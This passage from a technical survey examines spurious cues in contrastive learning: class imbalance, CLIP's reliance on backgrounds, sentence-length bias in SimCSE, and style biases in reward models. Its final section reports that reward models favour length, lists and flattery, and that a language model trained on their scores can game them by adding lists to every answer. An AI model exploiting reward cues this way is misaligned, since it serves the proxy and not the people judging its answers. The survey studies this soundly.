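Jeong and colleagues arrived at this by asking which arrangement of class centres minimises each loss. The ideal arrangement for classifying $K$ classes is a regular simplex, in which every class collapses to one point and all pairs of centres have the same cosine similarity, $-1/(K-1)$. Three classes would lie 120 degrees apart on a circle. The paper that introduced BCL claimed that a regular simplex minimises the BCL loss. Jeong and colleagues prove that this is wrong for imbalanced data, because the loss cannot reach the lower bound used in the original proof.

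The reason is easy to see from the gradient. If the centres form a regular simplex, BCL separates classes $i$ and $k$ with a force proportional to

$$|B_i|+|B_k| .$$

The centres can stay in place only if this sum is the same for every pair. In a batch containing all of CIFAR-100-LT, the sum would be 977 images for the two largest classes and 10 for the two smallest, so the largest classes would push each other further apart. FBCL gives every pair equal weight, and its minimum is a regular simplex. Equal weighting also makes the penalty on each class's spread about equal, whereas in BCL it is roughly proportional to the class's share of the batch.

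The proofs assume that every batch contains all classes and that the embedding has at least $K-1$ dimensions. In real training on CIFAR-100-LT, the average similarity between class centres was 0.30 with BCL and 0.23 with FBCL, both far from the ideal of −0.01 for a regular simplex. FBCL brings the centres closer to that ideal, but we can't conclude that its gain of 0.4 points comes from reaching the better geometry.

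Equal spread does not guarantee high accuracy either. On ImageNet-LT, a version without the averaging over positives gave all three groups of classes almost the same spread (0.60, 0.62 and 0.60) but had the lowest accuracy of the supervised versions, 55.4%. On CIFAR-100-LT, the other balancing schemes did not improve on BCL's 51.7%. Weighting each anchor by the inverse frequency of its class gave 51.5%, and filling the batches with equally many images per class gave 46.8%.

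### A guarantee for the average loss

A separate line of theory asks how many labelled images a supervised contrastive loss needs before its value on the training data is a reliable guide to its value on new data. In *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), Nong and Ledent study the average

$$L(f)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\rho_r L_r(f),$$

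where $\rho_r$ is the probability of class $r$, $R$ is the number of classes, and $L_r$ is the expected loss for anchors of class $r$. Earlier bounds required an equally good estimate of every $L_r$, so the number of images grew with $1/\rho_{\min}$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest class. On CIFAR-100-LT that is a factor of about 2,170. Nong and Ledent replace it with the number of classes, here 100, whatever the distribution over classes.

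The improvement is possible because a rare class hardly affects the average. If the estimated loss for the smallest class were wrong by 5, the average would be wrong by only 0.002. An error that small hardly matters for predicting the average loss, but the bound therefore guarantees nothing about accuracy on rare classes. A balanced test gives the smallest class a weight of 1%, more than 20 times its share of the training data.

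Their second result brings the requirement down further, to roughly the number of negatives $k$, with a new way of estimating the loss. It first allows negatives from the anchor's own class and then corrects for them, much like debiased contrastive learning. The bound includes a factor of $1/(1-\tau)^2$, where

$$\tau=1-\sum_{r=1}^{R}\rho_r(1-\rho_r)^k$$

is the probability that at least one of $k$ random negatives belongs to the anchor's class. With 255 random negatives on CIFAR-100-LT, $\tau$ is about 0.93 and the factor is about 180. The result is therefore most informative when there are far more classes than negatives, as the title suggests.

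Nong and Ledent also tested the new estimate on small image datasets in which one class made up about half the images. They measured performance on the five rarest classes with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With three negatives per anchor on MNIST, a small network scored 0.92 with the new estimate and 0.78 with the old one. With seven negatives, the scores were 0.93 and 0.25. But in a second experiment with a convolutional network, the ordinary supervised contrastive loss did about as well as the new estimate on the imbalanced datasets. Both scored 0.98 on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the supervised loss scored 0.68 and the new estimate at most 0.66. The experiments compare contrastive losses only with one another, so they cannot show whether a contrastive loss helps rare classes.

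### Retraining only the classifier

Few-shot accuracy can also rise without any change to the embeddings. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measured by how much in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They trained a network with Balanced Softmax, a classification loss that takes class sizes into account:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\pi_y\,e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_c \pi_c\,e^{\ell_c}} .$$

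Here $\ell_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the share of that class in the training data. During training, a class with 500 images starts with an advantage of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ over a class with 5, so the network has to learn a higher score for the rare class to offset this. The advantage disappears at test time, when the classifier uses the scores alone.

Terven and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained only the last layer for another 40 passes, on batches with eight images from each of up to 16 randomly chosen classes. Accuracy in per cent was:

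| Dataset | Last layer | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | Original | 61.9 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Retrained | 57.2 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 41.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | Original | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | Retrained | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT | Original | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| Places-LT | Retrained | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

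Retraining raised few-shot accuracy by 5 to 10 points on these datasets, far more than any change of contrastive loss did in Jeong and colleagues' experiments. Part of the rise may be an overcorrection, because balanced batches already make all classes equally common and the loss still contains the original class shares. If training converged fully, the classifier would favour a class with 5 images over one with 500 by a factor of 100, beyond what the images support. On Places-LT, many-shot classes did end up with the lowest accuracy of the three groups. Terven and colleagues did not test the second stage without the class shares in the loss.

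The retrained classifier's few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT is 45.1%, higher than the published figures for PaCo (39.1%) and BCL (36.6%). Terven and colleagues list those figures only for context and caution that they are not directly comparable. The 45.1% also seems to include many classes that others would count as medium-shot. Terven and colleagues' overall accuracies are almost exactly the plain averages of the three groups' accuracies, so each group must contain about a third of the classes. In the usual division of ImageNet-LT, which reproduces the overall figures of Jeong and colleagues, only about one class in seven is few-shot.

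### What the contrastive term contributes

Jeong and colleagues used the same augmentations and the same classification loss, which is mathematically identical to Balanced Softmax, with all four contrastive losses in their framework, so neither can explain the differences in their results. Switching from SimCLR to FBCL raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT by 1.4 points on many-shot classes and 1.3 on few-shot classes. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on few-shot classes but lowered it on many-shot classes, so the contrastive gain looks like a small but real improvement in the embeddings.

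The size of the gain from adding a contrastive term is less certain. On ImageNet-LT, Jeong and colleagues' framework reached 55.2% with SimCLR as the contrastive term, and they list 52.0% for logit adjustment, which uses the same classification loss alone. But the 52.0% comes from an earlier paper with its own training settings. Their framework also uses RandAugment, which applies strong, randomly chosen image alterations, and they did not test it without the contrastive term. They did test a network without a contrastive loss on artificial data with five classes, where ordinary supervised training reached 73.8% and FBCL 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points over five runs.

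The transfer tests give indirect support. Frozen encoders trained with both losses on ImageNet-LT averaged between 68.5% and 69.1% on the 11 other datasets, compared with 64.2% for ordinary supervised training. Each dataset had a newly fitted linear head, so a better-balanced ImageNet classifier cannot explain the difference, although better augmentation could.

Training settings can matter more than either the contrastive term or the classifier. Terven and colleagues got 40.7% on CIFAR-100-LT with Balanced Softmax, using only random crops and flips as augmentation, but they cite a published 50.8% for the same loss with a different training recipe. The supervised contrastive losses in Jeong's framework reach 51.5% to 52.1%, about one point above that published figure. PaCo is similarly sensitive on ImageNet-LT. Its published accuracy is 57.0%, but it reached only 48.9% when Jeong and colleagues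 trained it for 90 epochs, while BCL reached 56.0% with the same number of epochs.

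## Captions as the second view: image-text models under distribution shift

Supervised contrastive training needs someone to assign every image to a class. CLIP, which several experiments above used as a pretrained encoder, instead takes its positives from the text that already accompanies many images on the web. The positive for an image is its own caption, and the negatives are the captions of the other images in the batch.

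This changes which features are useful in training. Recording the grass behind a cow helps to match two crops of one photograph, but it helps to match the photograph with its caption only if the caption mentions grass or something that grass helps to predict. If 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, an encoder that records only the ground can rule out most captions about camels for a photograph with grass, even if no caption contains the word "grass". The random bits that Chen and colleagues added to images would be useless here, because they have no connection with the captions.

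### The two-way loss and classification from text

CLIP trains one encoder for images and another for text. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

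The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for an image, and the right-hand one measures how well it picks the right image for a caption. Each is an ordinary InfoNCE loss. The temperature $\tau$ is learned during training.

A trained CLIP model can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a cow", and the program chooses the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. No linear head is trained on labelled data, where it could learn to rely on the background, so any such reliance has to come from pre-training.

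### The evidence from shifted ImageNet tests

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. The paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that zero-shot CLIP models are much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of the same accuracy. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from ImageNet-v2, a newer test set for the same classes. Most ImageNet models score about 12 points lower on it than on the original test, while the CLIP models score only about 6 points lower.

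More accurate models usually do better on shifted tests too, so researchers compare models by effective robustness. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the original test, using only models trained on ImageNet. The effective robustness of another model $f$ is its distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big).$$

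For example, if ImageNet models with 75% accuracy typically score 63% on the shifted test, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

CLIP loses much of this advantage with further training on labels. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that effective robustness dropped significantly after fitting a linear head on ImageNet over a frozen CLIP encoder. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a drop after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and also finds that some CLIP models are not robust even when used zero-shot, with prompts alone.

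### Holding the images fixed

CLIP differs from ordinary supervised training in the number of images, their source, the use of text in training, the use of prompts in testing, and the loss. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. They ruled out the number of images because, in earlier work, training on random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of text by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. One network was trained on these images with the CLIP loss and another with the class labels. When accuracy under distribution shift was plotted against accuracy on the original test set, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's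 models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. They trained SimCLR on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, although the SimCLR model used no language model.

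Varying the prompts in over a hundred ways gave no real gain in effective robustness. SimCLR, SimSiam and SwAV encoders trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images, and that captions help only indirectly, by making such images easier to collect.

The comparison on ImageNet images is well controlled because both networks saw the same pictures, but it covers only one kind of caption. ImageNet photographs were chosen to show one of 1,000 objects, and a Flickr title such as "Reflected Duck" describes little else in the picture. The best model trained from scratch on the Flickr text alone reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. The experiment therefore does not rule out a benefit from longer captions or from many more captions. The YFCC experiment shows that similar robustness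 is possible without a text encoder, but it does not identify which property of the images produces it.

### Two ways in which the loss could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that the caption-based loss also contributes. They use linear encoders and a simplified loss without logarithms or exponentials. After training, the similarity between an image with features $z$ and a text with features $t$ is approximately

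$$z^{\top}C\,t,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\big[z\,t^{\top}\big],$$

where the average runs over the training pairs. A feature of the image therefore counts towards a word to the extent that the two occurred together in training.

Their first model has two classes, $y=\pm1$. The core feature varies around $y$ with variance $\sigma^2$, because cows differ in shape and colour. The background feature is close to $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class with probability $p$. If captions describe everything in the image, the score for the prompt of class $y'$ is

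$$y'\big[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{background}}\big].$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $p$ close to 1, the core feature has weight 2 and the background has weight 1. For an image whose background conflicts with its class, the correct prompt gets an average score of $2-1=1$ with a standard deviation of 2, so the model is right 69% of the time. A supervised classifier is right at most a third of the time under the same assumptions, which include far more input dimensions than a simple problem needs.

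Because cows vary in appearance, the background predicts the label more consistently, and a supervised classifier relies on it. Matching images to captions also requires telling one cow from another, which Xue and colleagues call intra-class contrasting. A second cow in the batch is a false negative in SimCLR, where the loss pushes members of the same class apart, but in image-text training it leads the encoder to represent what the cows look like, as long as the captions describe it.

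If the captions only say "cow", the weight of the core feature drops from 2 to 1, and accuracy on conflicting images drops to 50%. Describing the background variation in the captions makes no difference, because the class prompts don't describe a background.

The other mechanism is inter-class feature sharing. Most photographs of trees show green leaves, but a photograph of a wolf may have bare trees behind it. If its caption mentions the trees, the model can learn that trees need not be green. A supervised classifier is given only the label "wolf", which doesn't train it to use this information.

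In the model for this mechanism there are $m$ pairs of classes. A class's spurious feature is $\alpha$ times as strong as its core feature, and features that appear in images of other classes have $\beta$ times their usual strength. The caption-based loss gives perfect accuracy if

$$m>\frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(\alpha^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}-1+\beta^2\right).$$

Xue and colleagues give $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$ as a case where supervised accuracy is at most 60%. With these values, the condition requires more than 1,792 pairs, or about 3,600 classes. Even with 3,000 pairs, the captions would have to mention each incidental feature about 60% of the time. Below that rate, accuracy is at most 50%. Web captions may well mention these features less often, although a weaker spurious feature would make the condition much easier to meet.

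The experiments partly support the theory. In tests on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds and artificial captions, the caption-based loss was more robust than supervised training only when the captions described the variation among digits. Describing the background more precisely made little difference. On real captioned images, replacing the captions with class labels reduced robustness, and so did removing negatives from the anchor's own class from the loss.

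The result on replacing captions seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found no difference in robustness between Flickr captions and a bare template with the class name. The difference in data may explain the disagreement. Xue and colleagues used MSCOCO, whose captions describe everyday scenes with several objects, and Conceptual Captions, a set of images and text from the web. But their main comparison trained only a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, which means that much of what the models could represent came from earlier training. The CLIP models in that comparison were also less accurate than the supervised ones on the original test and about equally accurate on the shifted tests, so their advantage appears only after adjusting for original accuracy.

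The two papers can both be right. Fang and colleagues show that changing the images has a large effect, while adding ordinary captions to ImageNet photographs has no visible effect. Xue and colleagues show that the loss can help if the captions are detailed enough. Measuring how much it helps in practice would require training full-sized encoders on the same large, varied set of images and varying only how detailed the captions are.

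### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a benchmark called CounterAnimal around the weaknesses of CLIP, whereas the shifted ImageNet tests were designed around those of ImageNet models. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed unclear pictures by hand, labelled the backgrounds, and ran one CLIP model on the remaining photographs. They kept the classes where accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, and for each class they kept the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy.

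The final set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on the easier backgrounds and 5,926 on the harder ones. The model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the classes. ViT is a common network design. The letters after it give the model's size (B, L and bigG, from smallest to largest), and the number gives the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into. VGG-11 and ConvNext-L are other designs.

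| Model | Training images | Easier background | Harder background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
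| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| Supervised, VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| Supervised, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| Supervised, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Supervised, ConvNext-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Every model does worse on the harder backgrounds, and the CLIP models generally lose more than supervised networks of the same design. Some of this difference is associated with their lower overall accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the supervised ViT-B/16 do about equally well on the easier backgrounds, but the CLIP model is 4.7 points behind on the harder ones. The DataComp model, however, is only 1.6 points behind ConvNext-L, and OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is slightly ahead of VGG-11.

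Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. More data made little difference: LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, but the drop for ViT-L/14 was only 1.6 points smaller. Training ViT-L/14 on DataComp-1B, which is smaller than LAION-2B but carefully filtered, reduced the drop to 9.4 points.

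Filtering the training data may help mainly by raising accuracy overall. A ViT-B/16 trained on the filtered DataComp-1B scored 80.4% on the easier backgrounds and 64.2% on the harder ones, almost the same as the larger ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, but in this comparison the filtered data raised accuracy on the harder backgrounds little beyond what accuracy on the easier ones would predict.

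### What selection by CLIP's errors does to the comparison

Wang and colleagues chose the photographs to expose CLIP's errors, so the benchmark is bound to make CLIP look worse relative to other models. Suppose CLIP and supervised models each depend on the background in a fifth of all classes, independently, and lose 30 points in those classes and nothing elsewhere. Both then lose an average of 6 points over all classes, but in the classes where CLIP fails, CLIP loses 30 while the supervised models still lose an average of 6.

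ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because it consists of photographs that a supervised ResNet-50 misclassified. Neither test can show which kind of model relies more on spurious features in general. CounterAnimal is better evidence for a narrower claim, that CLIP models share certain background cues. The drops for models with other designs and training data support this claim, since those models were not used in the selection. The largest drop, 30.2 points, is for the model used in the selection and is probably inflated by chance.

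The animal's pose also changes with the background. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is standing, and a vulture in a tree has its wings folded. Pose may explain some of the drop, both in these models and in supervised ones.

Waterbirds avoids this problem because its birds are pasted onto their backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on it. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. So CLIP uses the background, though far less than a classifier that relied on nothing else. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, and it recognised only about 42% of spiders on a beach, which is worse than guessing.

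### Why the two theories disagree

Wang and colleagues also prove that CLIP can fail badly when the background conflicts with the class. They use the same kind of model and the same simplified loss as Xue and colleagues, but make the background feature stronger. If it is close to $\pm\mu$ instead of $\pm1$, then with $\sigma=1$ and $p$ close to 1, the average score of the correct prompt on a conflicting image becomes $2-\mu^2$. The standard deviation is still 2, which gives:

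| Strength of the background, $\mu$ | Accuracy on conflicting images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 45% |
| 2 | 16% |

The theorem requires $\mu$ to be at least 1.5 in this case. The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on how prominent the background is compared with the object. The theorem also doesn't cover supervised classifiers, so it shows that CLIP can fail but not that ordinary supervised training does at least as well.

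For that comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine kinds of object, with 80% of the objects in each class shown against a particular background colour. The CLIP loss gave no clear gain in robustness over supervised fine-tuning, whether the captions named only the object or also the background colour. Xue and colleagues' theory would predict little benefit here too, because neither caption describes how objects of the same class differ.

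### Newer tests and encoders

Later work confirms some of these findings but not the ranking of CLIP below supervised models. *From What to How* (2025) examined several sizes of CLIP and found over 220 failures, including some caused by spurious visual cues, text in the image, and class names with two meanings, such as "crane". The larger models were again more robust. CLIP handled spurious cues better than linear classifiers did, but it was much worse with ambiguous names and text in images. One would expect both weaknesses in a model that learns and predicts classes through words.

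CounterAnimal is still in use. *SwordBench* (2026) uses it in experiments on altering image embeddings and still describes it as evidence that CLIP's predictions depend partly on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) has a design with less selection bias. It puts each of 33 classes on every background in a fixed list, so the choice of unusual background does not depend on any model's errors. However, the backgrounds are generated, so the images are less natural than those in CounterAnimal.

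In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) remove the background's influence after training. They use a segmentation program to divide an image into objects, place each object on a grey background, crop the image around it, and classify the crop that seems to show the main object. With SigLIP, a successor of CLIP that evaluates each image-text pair separately instead of choosing among all the captions in a batch, this method reached 78.5% accuracy on the background subset of ImageNet-D, a difficult test. LLaVA 1.5, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model, reached 73.3%.

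Like the background replacement that Ryali and colleagues used in training, this only works if the program finds the right object. Rubinstein and colleagues tried two ways of choosing it. One needs the correct class label, which isn't available in practice, so they used it only to measure how well the embeddings could perform. They describe choosing the object as the remaining difficulty.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) edits the encoder instead of the image. It breaks the weights in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 into 4,096 directions and describes each in a few words. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations, and the method switches off every direction rated 3 or higher. The aim is to make the classifier more robust on Waterbirds without retraining.

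## Sentence length as a cue in text embeddings and reward models

CLIP uses a caption as the second view of an image, but a sentence on its own has no second view, and changing even one word to create one can change its meaning. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) instead passes the same sentence twice through a pre-trained language model, with dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, as the only augmentation. The two passes switch off different units, so they give slightly different embeddings, which form the positive pair. The other sentences in the batch are the negatives, and the loss is InfoNCE.

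They evaluate the embeddings on pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity of meaning. The score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarities, multiplied by 100. There is no linear head to fit, so anything that affects the cosine similarity affects the score directly. On the development set of one such test, STS-B, dropout did better than every alteration of the text:

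| Change to the text, besides dropout | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5 |
| Cropping away 10% | 77.8 |
| Replacing one word with a synonym | 77.4 |
| Deleting one word | 75.9 |
| Cropping away 30% | 63.6 |
| Letting a language model replace 15% of the words | 62.2 |

However, some noise is necessary. Without dropout the score fell to 71.1, and with the same units switched off in both passes it fell to 43.6. In both cases the two views have identical embeddings, so the pull term is constant and only the push term affects training. Gao and colleagues found that the embeddings still spread out, but sentences that people rated as close in meaning moved further apart.

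### Why length identifies the positive

Dropout changes the network's activations but not its input, so the two views have identical text and therefore the same length. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) argue in *ESimCSE* that this makes length a cue. The language model encodes each word's position, so an embedding can record the sentence's length. The two sentences in a positive pair always match in length and those in a negative pair usually don't, so length helps the model identify the positive, much like the random bits that Chen and colleagues added to images.

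To illustrate how much sentence length could help, suppose sentences had 20 equally common lengths. SimCSE's best batch size with the smaller BERT model is 64, which gives each anchor 63 negatives, and about three of these would share the anchor's length. An encoder that recorded only length would then have a loss of about $\ln(1+63/20)=1.42$, compared with $\ln 64=4.16$ for guessing. Length alone would provide about two thirds of the possible reduction in loss.

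But the words identify the positive even better than length does, and training starts from a model that already represents them. Length can therefore help the encoder but isn't necessary, and the only way to find out how much the encoder relies on it is to measure.

### A small average gap that hides larger ones

Wu and colleagues tested the published SimCSE model on seven similarity datasets. They split each dataset into sentence pairs whose lengths differ by at most 3 and pairs whose lengths differ by more. For each group, they computed the average difference between the model's similarity score and the human rating, both on a scale of 100. Averaged over the datasets, the difference was 18.18 for pairs of similar length and 16.34 for the others. They take this gap of 1.84 as confirmation that SimCSE overrates pairs of similar length.

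After their repair, the gap was only 0.71. The separate datasets make this less convincing. The table shows the figure for similar lengths minus the figure for different lengths:

| Dataset | SimCSE | ESimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 0.36 | −0.96 |
| STS13 | 7.07 | 4.83 |
| STS14 | 7.63 | 6.99 |
| STS15 | 0.24 | −1.81 |
| STS16 | −4.83 | −5.39 |
| STS-B | 0.79 | −0.59 |
| SICK-R | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| Average | 1.84 | 0.71 |
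| Average size, ignoring the sign | 3.23 | 3.21 |

Most of SimCSE's average gap comes from two datasets, and the gap in STS16 has the opposite sign. The repair clearly narrowed the gap in STS13. In the other datasets, the typical size of the gap hardly changed, and the average fell mainly because more gaps became negative and cancelled the positive ones.

The comparison also doesn't control for meaning. SimCSE gives even loosely related sentences a similarity well above zero (about 26 in another of the paper's experiments), so it tends to overrate pairs that people rate as unrelated. If such pairs are more common among sentences of similar length in a dataset, a gap will appear even if the model ignores length.

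A better test would lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning. Wu and colleagues give an example that nearly does this, in which repeating five words of a 14-word sentence lowered its similarity to the original only from 1.0 to 0.98. They use the example to show that repetition is harmless, and they don't name the model that produced the scores. If it was SimCSE, the example also suggests that length by itself has little effect on similarity.

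*DebCSE* (2023) nevertheless describes sentence-length bias as a known property of SimCSE. The argument for the bias is sound, but these measurements are weak evidence of its size.

### Repeating words

The repair makes the second view longer. Before encoding it, the program splits the sentence into $N$ word pieces and repeats some of them at random. The number of repeated pieces is a random whole number between 0 and

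$$\max\big(2,\ \lfloor \rho N\rfloor\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the maximum repetition rate. The best value was 0.32, so a sentence of 20 pieces gets up to six extra. This weakens the cue without removing it. If all seven possible numbers are equally likely, one pair in seven still has equal lengths, and the others differ by no more than six. As with replacing the background in a minority of image views, that may be enough.

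Wu and colleagues compared other ways of lengthening the sentence. On the STS-B development set, where SimCSE scored 82.45, the results were:

| Method of lengthening | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Inserting common function words | 81.72 |
| Inserting a blank placeholder | 83.08 |
| Inserting words predicted by a language model | 84.18 |
| Repeating whole words | 84.40 |
| Repeating word pieces | 84.85 |

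All five stop positive pairs from always having the same length, but function words made the embeddings worse than SimCSE's, probably because these words can change a sentence's meaning.

Wu and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, keeping the positives as they were and filling each batch with sentences of similar length. Length then can't distinguish the positive from the negatives, which is the situation in Proposition 2 of Robinson and colleagues. The scores ranged from 81.92 to 83.00, no clear improvement on SimCSE. Wu and colleagues suggest that grouping sentences by length limits which ones the loss can compare. Also, even the finest grouping separated only the short sentences and put all those of length 8 or more together, which presumably includes most of the Wikipedia sentences used for training. Most batches would therefore still have contained many different lengths, so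 the experiment hardly tests the proposition.

Labelled data are another source of positives with different lengths. Gao and colleagues also trained a supervised version on pairs in which one sentence entails the other. These pairs differ in wording and often in length. The average over the seven tests rose from 76.3 to 81.6, although much of this gain probably comes from the human judgements of meaning rather than the differences in length. The training data also contain a contradiction of each sentence, and using these as extra negatives raised the STS-B development score from 84.9 to 86.2. A contradiction usually shares the sentence's topic, so an encoder can't separate the two by topic alone.

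### The momentum queue and the size of the gains

ESimCSE's other change concerns the negatives and has nothing to do with length. Larger batches had made SimCSE worse, so Wu and colleagues add negatives through momentum contrast, with a queue of earlier embeddings. The weights $\theta_m$ of the encoder that produces them slowly follow the main encoder's weights $\theta_e$:

$$\theta_m\leftarrow 0.995\,\theta_m+0.005\,\theta_e .$$

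The best queue held 2.5 batches, or 160 embeddings, which gives each anchor 223 negatives instead of 63.

On the STS-B development set, repetition alone raised the score from 82.45 to 84.09, the queue alone raised it to 83.98, and the two together raised it to 84.85. The queue does not alter the length cue, yet it raised the score almost as much as repetition did, so a higher score alone is not evidence that a model relies less on length.

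The full method's development score also varies a good deal across queue sizes, from 83.03 with 128 embeddings to 84.85 with 160 and 82.66 with 192. Wu and colleagues chose the best setting on this same development set, which makes the gain look larger than it is. On the seven test sets, which are more reliable, the average rose from 76.25 to 78.27 with the smaller BERT model, and by 0.55 to 0.90 points with three other language models. When *MCSE* (2022) retrained SimCSE with the smaller BERT model, the average was 74.9 ± 1.1, below the published figure. So the two-point gain is probably real, but the smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

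The problem may be more serious for longer texts. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) found that contrastive training spread embeddings evenly only for texts whose lengths fell within the training range. Its remedy, like word repetition, is based on the principle that a lengthened copy of a text should keep the same meaning and be as similar to other texts as the original.

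### Length and style in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. To build one, developers collect comparisons in which people see two answers to a prompt $x$ and choose the better one. The reward model $r$ learns to give the chosen answer $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_r$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rm}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)=-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}},$$

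where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The right-hand form looks like InfoNCE with a single negative, but it compares two scores and doesn't pull any embeddings together. Papers that describe such training as "contrastive" may mean only this.

A reward model can reduce this loss by using any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. If the answers differed in no other way, the model would minimise the loss by scoring the answer with the list $\ln(0.655/0.345)=0.64$ higher. That is a reasonable way to predict the choices, but a language model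 trained on these scores can gain the extra 0.64 by putting a list in every answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured such preferences by having a language model rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger and the rest stayed about the same. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was lowest for lists, which people also tended to prefer, so list formatting isn't entirely a spurious cue.

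### Contrastive losses on a reward model's embeddings

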